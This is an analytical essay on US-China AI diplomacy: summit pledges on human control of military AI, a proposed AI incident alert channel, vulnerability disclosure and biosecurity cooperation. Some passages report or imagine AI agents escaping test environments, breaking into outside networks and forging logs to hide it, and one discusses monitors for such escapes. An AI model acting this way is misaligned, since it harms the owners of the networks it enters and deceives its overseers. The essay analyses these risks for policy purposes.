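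The omission doesn't prove that Xi disagreed. The first Chinese text from Lima also left things out, which the ministry added within hours. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used that sentence in 1985, so it needed little negotiation. To write a sentence on military AI, the two sides would have had to choose between Bessent's versions.

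Both militaries would have to give up a lot under the strict rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. It would lose much of that speed if a person had to approve each decision. On the American side, Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand the use of AI and drones. Because the strict rule would constrain both militaries so much, it would be worth having, but it is probably not what the presidents agreed to.

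The administration could show that it meant the strict rule by putting it into American law. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement as the US military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed either. Beijing could read such a law, and it would bind American commanders regardless of what Xi thinks he agreed to.

The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced on the same day as Bessent's interview are even vaguer. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

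### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the press reports of Bessent's interview afterwards mention a session. Officials may have met privately. The governments could also count the presidents' hour-long conversation as the promised "exchange", because neither had said who had to attend.

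Trump and Xi agreed to create the Board of Trade at the same May summit that revived the AI talks. The Board first met by video on 13 November, and within a week China's Commerce Ministry had announced the meeting and plans for a working group on agriculture, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. So the two governments can turn a summit promise into a working body within six months, and tell the public about it, when they want to. But AI safety has fewer people on either side pushing for results than trade, which has ministries, companies and farmers behind it.

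### Why leaders may want an agreement without content

An empty agreement is easy to reach because neither side has to give anything up and both leaders can gain politically. A joint announcement is therefore very weak evidence that an agreement will reduce any danger.

The most obvious gain is having a result to announce. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and were due to meet again in Miami in December, so their officials needed regular announcements. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides might choose farm trade, which he considered much simpler than AI, in order "to show more results". A vague sentence about AI is easier to agree on than a substantive deal on either subject.

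Leaders may also want to look responsible. Stokes and Remler recommend talks partly for this reason, writing that if China walks out or grandstands, Washington looks responsible and Beijing "looks recalcitrant". Beijing can make the same calculation about Washington. Each side then has a reason to attend talks but little reason to concede anything.

The third motive is delay, which American hawks suspect Beijing of seeking. They argue that China is behind in AI and benefits from a long series of friendly meetings because these make Washington hesitate to tighten export controls. Stokes and Remler expect critics to say that diplomacy encourages "accommodation to Beijing" and that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China.

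The evidence for stalling is mixed. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cited American reports that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips. When reporters asked Trump on 16 November about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". But the Commerce Department published its rule on remote access to chips that same day, and the rule took effect on the day of the summit. The Biden administration also tightened its chip controls about two weeks after the Lima meeting. If Beijing was using the talks to stop new controls, it had little success, although the controls might have come sooner or been stricter without the talks.

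Delay can suit the leading country too, because American companies face no joint limit on their models while the two governments are only exchanging views. The Korea Times observed that both leaders seemed to believe time was on their side. If so, each has a reason to prefer open-ended talks to an agreement that requires something now.

### Can a vague pledge start real work?

The best defence of these pledges is that officials can't begin detailed work until their leaders have said it is allowed. Sullivan made this argument in Lima, saying that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there. The argument may be especially true in China, where an official takes less risk in proposing nuclear talks with Americans if Xi has already endorsed the subject.

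The two governments had plenty to work on after Lima. Stokes and Remler suggest that experts could settle what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, then move on to conventional forces. They ask, for example, what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials could write such scenarios without revealing much about their own weapons.

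Little or none of the work that was supposed to justify the pledge seems to have happened for at least 18 months after it was made. According to AI Safety in China, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks between their Geneva meeting in May 2024 and the Beijing summit two years later. In May 2026 Stokes and Remler were still proposing to move the nuclear subject to the working level.

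This is an unfair test of what a vague pledge can do when both governments want to build on it, because Biden had only nine weeks left in office and the next administration dismissed AI safety for a year. But Sullivan knew about the transition when he made the argument, and a pledge that named officials and a first meeting would have been somewhat harder to ignore. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking came with a schedule, and talks began within three months. The administration at that time also had more than a year left in office, so the schedule doesn't fully explain why talks began so quickly.

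The 2024 statement may still have done some good. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on it, and by Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding applies the same principle to a wider range of weapons. Both steps are easier because Xi has already accepted the principle once. To show that Shenzhen did more than repeat the 2024 statement, the two governments could publish the military understanding in English and Chinese. This would show which of Bessent's two rules Xi accepted, without requiring inspections or revealing secrets.

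## Warning each other about cyberattacks and AI incidents

A government that promptly admits an accident with its own AI helps its rival but also itself, because the rival is less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. The incident channel could therefore be worth having even if neither side offers anything else in return. The subject became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems and in one case forged logs to hide what they had done, as The Indian Express reported.

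It is less certain that the channel will work, because Beijing has left American calls unanswered in several crises. The two sides could also exchange warnings about criminals and knowledge of software flaws, but these are harder to share because each government hacks the other and relies on secrets to do it.

### Admitting one's own accidents

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets loose in the network of a Chinese power company. If Washington warns Beijing promptly, Beijing can remove the agent sooner and doesn't have to guess whether an attack has begun. The warning would cause Washington some embarrassment and reveal something about what American agents can do, though Chinese investigators would learn much of that from the break-in itself. The company that built the agent would probably lose the most, since it may face lawsuits and lose customers.

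In the simple model, Washington's own benefit from calling China, $b$, is the lower risk that China retaliates for something nobody ordered. After a serious incident, $b$ probably exceeds $c$, so Washington should want to call even if China promises nothing in return. An agreement would ensure that someone in China takes the call and has some reason to believe it.

China has also shown some interest. Its 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Karson and Koh, who wrote the proposal, think China is less likely to demand concessions for taking part if it sees roughly the same danger as the US does.

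At first, the United States would probably give most of the warnings, because its AI agents are more capable. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies discuss. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already exploited a loophole in a sealed test environment, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), so China may soon have incidents to report too.

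China might not report AI incidents. The Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, with the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer, took China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing would close itself off after a major AI incident rather than share what happened. This seems likely for an accident that stays inside China. But if a Chinese AI agent broke into an American company, the company could find traces of the intrusion, and Beijing would have more to lose by keeping quiet.

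### From "police themselves" to an incident channel

Before the September talks, Washington floated the idea of asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a source quoted by The Indian Express. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue between the two countries, sounded out the Chinese side on American proposals.

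Starting with the companies makes some sense, because their engineers are often the first to notice that an agent has escaped and the only people who can switch it off. But the US government was accusing several of the same Chinese companies of copying American models. A Chinese laboratory would also need at least tacit permission from its government to tell an American competitor about a security failure.

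On 20 September, Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a notification system for governments, covering AI incidents that could threaten national security. He didn't explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A day later, Beijing had not said whether it would accept, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

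China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel on 26 September. It took less than a week, probably because the text required so little of China. Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had spent little time on AI and mostly discussed his new name for it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

American opponents of AI regulation can tolerate such a channel. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against any enforceable limits but accepts crisis channels, because they would not constrain American AI development. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance".

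The companies have no formal part in the plan. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the channel could easily be set up but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. On 17 November, seven weeks after the agreement, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

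### One imagined incident

At 6 p.m. on a winter Friday in San Francisco, which is 10 a.m. on Saturday in China, an American company is testing a new agent's hacking skills. Without being told to, the agent gets out of its test environment, finds an unknown flaw in widely used file-transfer software, and uses it to enter the network of a hospital group in Chengdu.

The hospital's engineers notice strange traffic within an hour. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators four hours to report a serious incident, or one hour if it affects critical infrastructure, so the Cyberspace Administration of China could know by early afternoon. The American company notices a problem at about the same time, but it can't trust the agent's logs and needs until midnight to work out where the agent went. No federal AI law requires it to tell anyone, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days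 to report most incidents.

Even if the company decides to tell the government, it has to guess which agency to call. The Treasury negotiated the channel, the NSA runs the classified tests of hacking ability, and CAISI, the civilian testing centre, knows the companies. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could send the message, with CAISI supplying the technical knowledge.

The obvious office to contact in China is the Foreign Ministry, where it is 4 p.m. on Saturday. The official on duty probably can't judge a technical message and will want instructions before replying. The hospital's report may be with a different agency, the Cyberspace Administration. Karson and Koh therefore consider letting that agency lead on the Chinese side, since it has technical staff and is close to the senior leadership.

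Washington can disclose the addresses of the servers the agent used, the times of its connections and the hospital machines it reached. It would leave out the model's parameters and the details of how the agent escaped. The flaw in the file-transfer software is more difficult, because the hospital can't reliably keep the agent out without knowing about it. But if Washington describes the flaw, Chinese state hackers can use it against Americans until the software's maker releases a fix, and the NSA may already be using it in other Chinese networks.

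Beijing can check Washington's account by having the hospital compare the American list with its own records. If the two match, and the traffic stops at the minute Washington said the company would shut the agent down, the Americans have identified the right system. That doesn't prove the break-in was an accident, because American spies whose operation had gone wrong could supply the same details.

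The call should reassure Beijing only if a guilty government would have been less likely to make it. Say Beijing initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30% and assumes that an innocent United States would certainly call. Let $x$ be the probability that a guilty one would make the same call as a cover story. After the call, the chance that the attack was deliberate is

$$\frac{0.3x}{0.3x + 0.7}$$

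If $x$ is 1, Beijing learns nothing from the call and the chance stays at 30%. If $x$ is 0.1, the chance falls to about 4%.

Washington can lower $x$ by calling before the victim notices the attack, because spies who are still undetected have little reason to confess. In the example, the hospital noticed while the company was still reading logs, so Washington lost that advantage. Washington can also lower $x$ by disclosing the flaw, which would ruin any other operation that depended on it. The most convincing disclosure is therefore also the one that requires Washington to give up the most.

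A working channel would also make silence look more suspicious. If Beijing expects an innocent government to call, it will take the hours of silence on Saturday as a sign of guilt, even though officials in Washington are asleep and know nothing.

### What the channel would need

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. If the agent in the imagined Chengdu case only copied patient files, their definition might not cover what happened, even though Beijing would have good reason to suspect espionage.

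Other experts differ on which incidents would prompt a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, while Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more calls, mostly about trivial break-ins, while Chan's would miss quiet break-ins that look like spying. A better rule might cover any incident that the victim could reasonably take for an attack by the other state, however little damage it does. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* mentioned notices about such incidents as one possible use of the system.

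The governments would also need to hear about accidents from their own companies. Triolo thinks each government must first require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak in both countries, but they would not wait for it to improve before starting on the channel, because setting that up will also take time.

Agreeing on a message format in advance would save hours. A form in both languages, with numbered fields for the time, the systems affected, the addresses involved and the help the sender wants, is less likely to be mistranslated than a conversation in the middle of the night. Karson and Koh suggest basing it on existing work such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. Sun Chenghao, quoted by The Straits Times, wants agreed contact points and a classification of incidents, and thinks these would help clarify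 facts and intentions early in a crisis. A form can also reach Beijing even if no one there has permission to answer it.

Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, and the Chengdu example suggests that some should be on duty at all hours. They would also need practice. During the Cold War, American and Soviet operators tested the line between Washington and Moscow every hour by sending each other harmless texts. Karson and Koh likewise want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the AI channel "operationally warm".

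The channel would still depend on good faith, because Karson and Koh would make it voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. A government could report the accidents its rival would trace anyway and hide the others. Traceable accidents are the most likely to start a crisis, so this is a smaller defect than it sounds, but the number of notices would not be a reliable measure of the number of accidents.

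### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have crisis lines. They announced a link between their presidents in 1998, agreed on a military telephone link in 2008 and added video to it in 2015, according to War on the Rocks. To use the military link, one capital sends the other a request for a joint call between senior officials (Fortune, 2023). Karson and Koh say a call requires 48 hours' notice.

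In February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reported that Wei didn't take the call. China's defence ministry later said that the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

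Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way if the incident is politically sensitive. Karson and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run the channel, because Beijing often cuts military contacts first when it wants to show displeasure. Christian Ruhl, who proposed such a line just after the Geneva talks, sees the neglect of existing lines as a reason to build a shared habit of using them. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) takes as models the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and a 1971 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union would tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons.

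In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to handle incident notices, agree on definitions, share information routinely and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two countries' navies and air forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular and the scope stays narrow. However, China broke off the maritime talks, among others, over Taiwan in August 2022, and they resumed only in 2024, so a narrow scope evidently offers limited protection against disputes over other issues.

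The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer parallel to an AI accident than the balloon is. American aircraft killed three Chinese journalists in what Washington said was a mistake. China did not answer calls on the presidential line, and Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for a week. Many Chinese people still don't believe the bombing was an accident. Beijing was the injured party, as it would be in the Chengdu example, and it would have looked weak taking a call from the country that had just bombed its embassy.

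For this reason, a written notice seems better than a phone call for the first contact. An official can read it without appearing to forgive anyone, and technicians can start checking it while the leaders decide whether to talk. If an accident reached nuclear command systems, the leaders would have to speak quickly, as Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA. But most accidents with AI agents won't be like that, so designing the whole channel around the presidents would be a mistake.

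The existing lines have sometimes worked. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack. Ruhl writes that Milley reportedly used the military link to assure his counterpart that none was coming. But in that case the Chinese side wanted reassurance, and no public insult had made talking harder.

### Warnings about criminals and terrorists

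The two countries could also share what they know about attacks by third parties. A few days' notice that a criminal group plans to use AI against hospitals could greatly help the country where the hospitals are. China Daily (2026) quoted an expert who wants the two governments to share information on malicious uses of AI, including threats to hospitals and power grids. The expert described such cooperation as "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

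The main risk for the side giving a warning is exposing its sources. From July 2022 to January 2023, the FBI had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and gave victims the keys to recover their files. If a foreign government had known where the keys came from, a leak could have ended the operation. China faces a further difficulty because its intelligence services have worked with hackers who also steal for themselves, so a criminal the US asks about may be one of Beijing's own contractors.

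A government giving a warning can remove details that could reveal its source, but the warning then becomes harder to believe. The American warning to Russia in March 2024 shows how this can go wrong. On 7 March the US embassy in Moscow announced that extremists planned to attack large gatherings in the city imminently, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. American officials also warned the Russian government privately, and The Washington Post later reported that they had named the Crocus City Hall as a possible target. On 19 March Vladimir Putin dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail meant to frighten Russians. Three days later Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at the hall.

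The two countries were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, yet Washington still shared the intelligence. American agencies have a standing "duty to warn" people, including foreigners, who face a threat of murder or serious injury, unless doing so would endanger sources or operations. Washington also gave up little by sharing the warning, because the Islamic State was an enemy of both governments.

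Putin's distrust was partly due to the war, but the warning was also hard to act on. Russian officials complained that it was too general, and the 48 hours passed without an attack. In December 2017, an American tip helped Russia arrest a group planning to bomb St Petersburg, and Putin telephoned Trump to thank him. Relations were poor then too, though much better than in 2024. The arrests let the Russians confirm the tip for themselves.

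A warning about an AI-assisted attack could often include something the receiver can test, such as the address of a server or a sample of the malicious code. If the US sent the warning, Chinese engineers could search their own networks for either without trusting the Americans. Warnings about people and plans are much harder to verify and reveal more about the sender's surveillance.

### Software flaws that neither side wants to give away

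Exchanging software flaws conflicts with the work of both countries' intelligence services. A flaw that the victim doesn't know about is one of the best ways into a network, and a government that discloses it permanently loses that access. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been hiding in the networks of American power, water and transport systems, in some cases for at least five years, so that they could disrupt those systems in a conflict. In October 2025 China accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

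Let $v$ be a secret flaw's value to a government as a means of attack, $q$ the probability that someone else finds it and uses it against that government's own country, and $L$ the damage this would do. Secrecy pays only if

$$v > q \cdot L$$

If $v$ is 6 and $L$ is 20, the government should keep the flaw secret when $q$ is below 0.3 and have it repaired when $q$ is higher. The US government has a formal procedure for weighing these interests, but it can still misjudge them. In 2017 the NSA lost control of a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and spread widely in China.

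AI probably makes secrecy less attractive. Once several companies have models that can search software for flaws as well as Claude Mythos can, $q$ rises because others will find the same flaw sooner, and $v$ falls because the target can use a model to find and repair it. For a while, though, this could make matters worse, because a government that expects its stock of flaws to lose value has a reason to use them soon.

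A government that decides to disclose a software flaw seldom needs an agreement with its rival, because it can tell the software's maker, whose fix protects both Chinese and American users. This is especially easy with open-source software, which both countries use widely. The former negotiators Kimmel polled thought repairing open-source software was one of the few feasible subjects for talks.

A Chinese rule in force since September 2021 complicates this route. Companies that make software or network equipment in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule also forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Writing a fix often takes weeks, so the government learns of many flaws while they can still be exploited.

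Later that year the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used around the world. An Alibaba engineer had discovered the flaw and told the American foundation that maintains the software. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The timing fits that explanation, but Chinese hackers were also getting better for other reasons.

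American companies have a reason to hesitate before reporting flaws in Chinese products, because the rule requires the maker to pass the report on to the Chinese government. Beijing could reduce the problem by promising not to let its intelligence services see such reports before a fix is ready, but nobody outside China could check that promise. Changing the rule to let makers publish a fix before they report the flaw would be easier to verify, but the ministry would then lose the early notice it seems to value.

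The American government has recently asked for similar control. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to leave further work to a small group in contact with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses, which they had reported to the government. The companies did not announce a pause in their 5 December *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

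The NSA both protects American secrets and reads other countries' messages, so it has two reasons to want such findings kept quiet. Beijing can't tell which reason matters more and will probably assume it is the second. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, $q$ is high and will keep rising.

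Replacing broken cryptography also takes much longer than fixing a faulty program, so early notice is unusually valuable. Washington could publicly advise everyone to stop using a weak method without telling Beijing how an attack works, and Chinese banks would get the warning at the same time as American ones.

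## Sharing test methods and intelligence on biological weapons

People who favour a deal often propose biological weapons as its first subject, for two reasons. Neither government has any use for a terrorist's virus, whereas intelligence agencies hoard software flaws because they can use them. An epidemic that began in either country could also reach the other within days. Xiao would start with biological weapons and AI-enabled hacking, and MacCarthy and Schonander include AI's potential to help people make biological weapons on their short list of risks for the official dialogue.

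Safeguards against biological weapons can be worth a lot even if an attack is unlikely. Suppose a Chinese safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by 0.01 percentage points, and such an epidemic would do $10 trillion of damage to the United States. The safeguard is then worth $1 billion a year to Americans. But it should be worth a similar amount to China, so Beijing has its own reason to adopt it and Washington shouldn't have to pay. Biology is therefore better suited to sharing knowledge than to bargaining. The main difficulties are that much of what testers know would also help someone make a weapon, and that each government suspects the other of wanting such weapons.

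### How much AI helps

AI models can answer questions about dangerous biology better than most specialists, but it is less clear how much they help a beginner in a laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

That summer the research group Active Site ran a trial with 153 novices. Half could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety filters off, and the other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in building a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could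 have changed this result. The trial makes a large effect from AI unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring, because newer models can correct bad advice more easily than they can make up for a user's lack of manual skill. The models in the trial are well over a year old. In computer-based tests, novices with AI already do much better than novices without it, and in one such study about 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In a July article listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quoted an expert who expected "a much more risky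 circumstance" within a year unless someone intervened.

Lewis (2026) is less worried, arguing in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI changes neither fact. These difficulties are a good reason to think governments won't use them, but they would not deter people who expect to die. Lewis also counts only two past attacks, in a salad bar and a subway car, omitting the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

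The evidence therefore doesn't show that today's models can make a beginner capable of bioterrorism, but it does justify testing each new generation of models. Both countries would learn more from these tests if they compared results.

### What 13 experts thought was feasible

In 2026 Kimmel asked two groups which AI safety topics the US and Chinese governments should discuss. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Barack Obama, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and the other was six people who work on AI safety in unofficial dialogues. Both groups gave each of twelve topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and one for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Some topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues' *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues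 on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), which analysed more than 40 policy and company documents.

Both groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable. But the former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair open-source software. The safety experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Four did best on feasibility and value combined:

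- the risk that current or near-future models help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

A terrorist attack with an engineered virus would fall under all of the first three topics, so biology scored very well. But the former officials thought only two topics were feasible, and neither was among those three. Biology must have scored well because the respondents thought it important, or because the safety experts were hopeful about it. A negotiator who wanted an early success might reasonably choose open-source software instead.

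The sample is too small for the exact ranking to mean much. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 2 to 5, that group's average would rise by 0.43, which could easily reorder the topics. Kimmel found the respondents through professional connections and referrals, and the former officials were all American, so the survey is weak evidence of what Beijing would find feasible. The gap between the groups is more believable than the ranking because it appeared on nearly every topic. It suggests that people who have negotiated for a government expect less than people who take part in unofficial talks, although the negotiators may be generalising from failures in other fields.

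### Tests for dangerous knowledge

A Chinese institute could use Active Site's basic design, with novices, a comparison group and eight weeks in a real laboratory, to run a similar trial on DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. Beijing would probably find the result more convincing than an American briefing. The two governments should share the detailed results privately, because publishing that one open-weight model is unusually good at this work would also alert terrorists to it.

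Singer would keep secret both the prompts that get past safeguards and the specialist knowledge that each side feeds into models in fields like biology. He would have the US government work closely with American developers, who are best placed to notice when a conversation is about to reveal sensitive information.

Test prompts are sensitive because testers look for the most a model can do, and anyone can use the methods that bring out its best performance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is useful in testing but also greatly improved performance on many tasks. They add that a precise score for a dangerous ability would help anyone seeking that ability measure their progress. For such reasons, they consider testing a harder subject for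 cooperation than shared procedures or research on verification. Biological testing is therefore politically attractive but technically one of the more delicate subjects. Sealed test environments might help, since early prototypes suggest that testers can keep their questions private while examining a model.

Sheehan offers a rule of thumb for deciding what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Let $H$ be the harm that Washington expects from unsafe Chinese models, and let $V$ be the harm it would suffer if Chinese models became twice as capable. If both harms change in proportion, sharing the technique pays when

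$$0.25H > 0.02V$$

In other words, $V$ must be less than 12.5 times $H$. Someone who thinks the main danger is China catching up could accept Sheehan's percentages and still refuse to share.

Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely. An average can also mislead, because a technique that makes a model 2% more capable overall might improve its virology skills by much more. The rule is therefore more useful for rejecting bad exchanges than for approving borderline ones. Where direct technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan proposes that the two sides discuss only their broad approaches to testing.

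### DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA online. A supplier that checks the order and the customer can stop an attacker who has a plan but still needs the DNA. This works whichever AI model the attacker used, even an open-weight model whose safeguards have been removed.

On 5 November 2026 the United States adopted a policy requiring researchers who receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. It covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't apply outside the US or to machines already in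 use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the rules to everyone.

China and the United States could agree on the same minimum length and compare how well their suppliers catch dangerous orders. They could also tell each other when a supplier refuses a suspicious customer, who might otherwise try a supplier in the other country. Such an agreement would be easier to verify than most, because each government could let the other place test orders with its suppliers.

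Some of the results would have to stay secret. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, but they also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. A list of the suppliers that failed would help regulators, but terrorists could use it to choose where to order. Sharing the disguises that fooled the screening software carries a similar risk. When Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins to get past such software, they worked privately with its makers on a fix before publishing in 2025. The two governments could do the same. Notices about refused customers should also leave out the sequences where possible, because a company's orders can reveal its research.

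An agreement may not be necessary for every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American market rules could spread screening abroad without diplomacy, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That could work for Chinese exporters, but companies that sell only within China wouldn't have that incentive.

### Attempted misuse and suspected groups

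AI companies see some of the people who try to get their models to help with weapons. If an American company noticed many accounts using the same cover story for suspicious biology questions, it could send Chinese companies a short description so that they could look for the same pattern. It should not share the conversations, because others could use a prompt that worked to get past the safeguards, and the answer may be dangerous too. It should also withhold users' names unless there is a serious criminal case, because most people who ask alarming questions are students, researchers or just curious, and Beijing could use the same arrangement to ask about dissidents.

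Sharing intelligence on a particular group could prevent an attack, but it is the least likely of these exchanges to become routine. As with warnings about hackers, the sender has to protect its sources. The other country's police mostly need an address, a shipment or a piece of equipment to look for, and rarely need to know which technical problem the group has solved. A warning that explained this could teach the method to anyone who read it.

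The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States took the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that China blames for attacks, off one of its terrorism lists. American officials would probably want to limit any intelligence exchange to people who can be shown to have an interest in weapons, whatever their politics.

### Publishing research on control

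The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and on keeping models under human control. It argues that a country that keeps the best technique to itself raises the chance that someone else will build an uncontrollable model. On this view, the United States might gain from publishing even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models used around the world.

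The main objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues cite training models on people's ratings of their answers, which improves both safety and performance. They also note that a rival might use safety research to make its systems more suitable for deployment. A business will give more work to an agent it trusts, so the Center for American Progress seems too confident when it says that better control techniques are not a long-term competitive advantage.

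The objection applies more to training methods than to methods of supervision. A monitor that detects an agent trying to leave its test environment doesn't make the agent more capable. Publishing every detail of the monitor could help people or later models evade it, but the general method would still be useful to a Chinese laboratory. Washington has a strong reason to share such methods, because an escaped Chinese agent could do as much damage in the United States as an American one.

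### Nuclear locks and nuclear laboratories

The United States has given safety technology to a more dangerous rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

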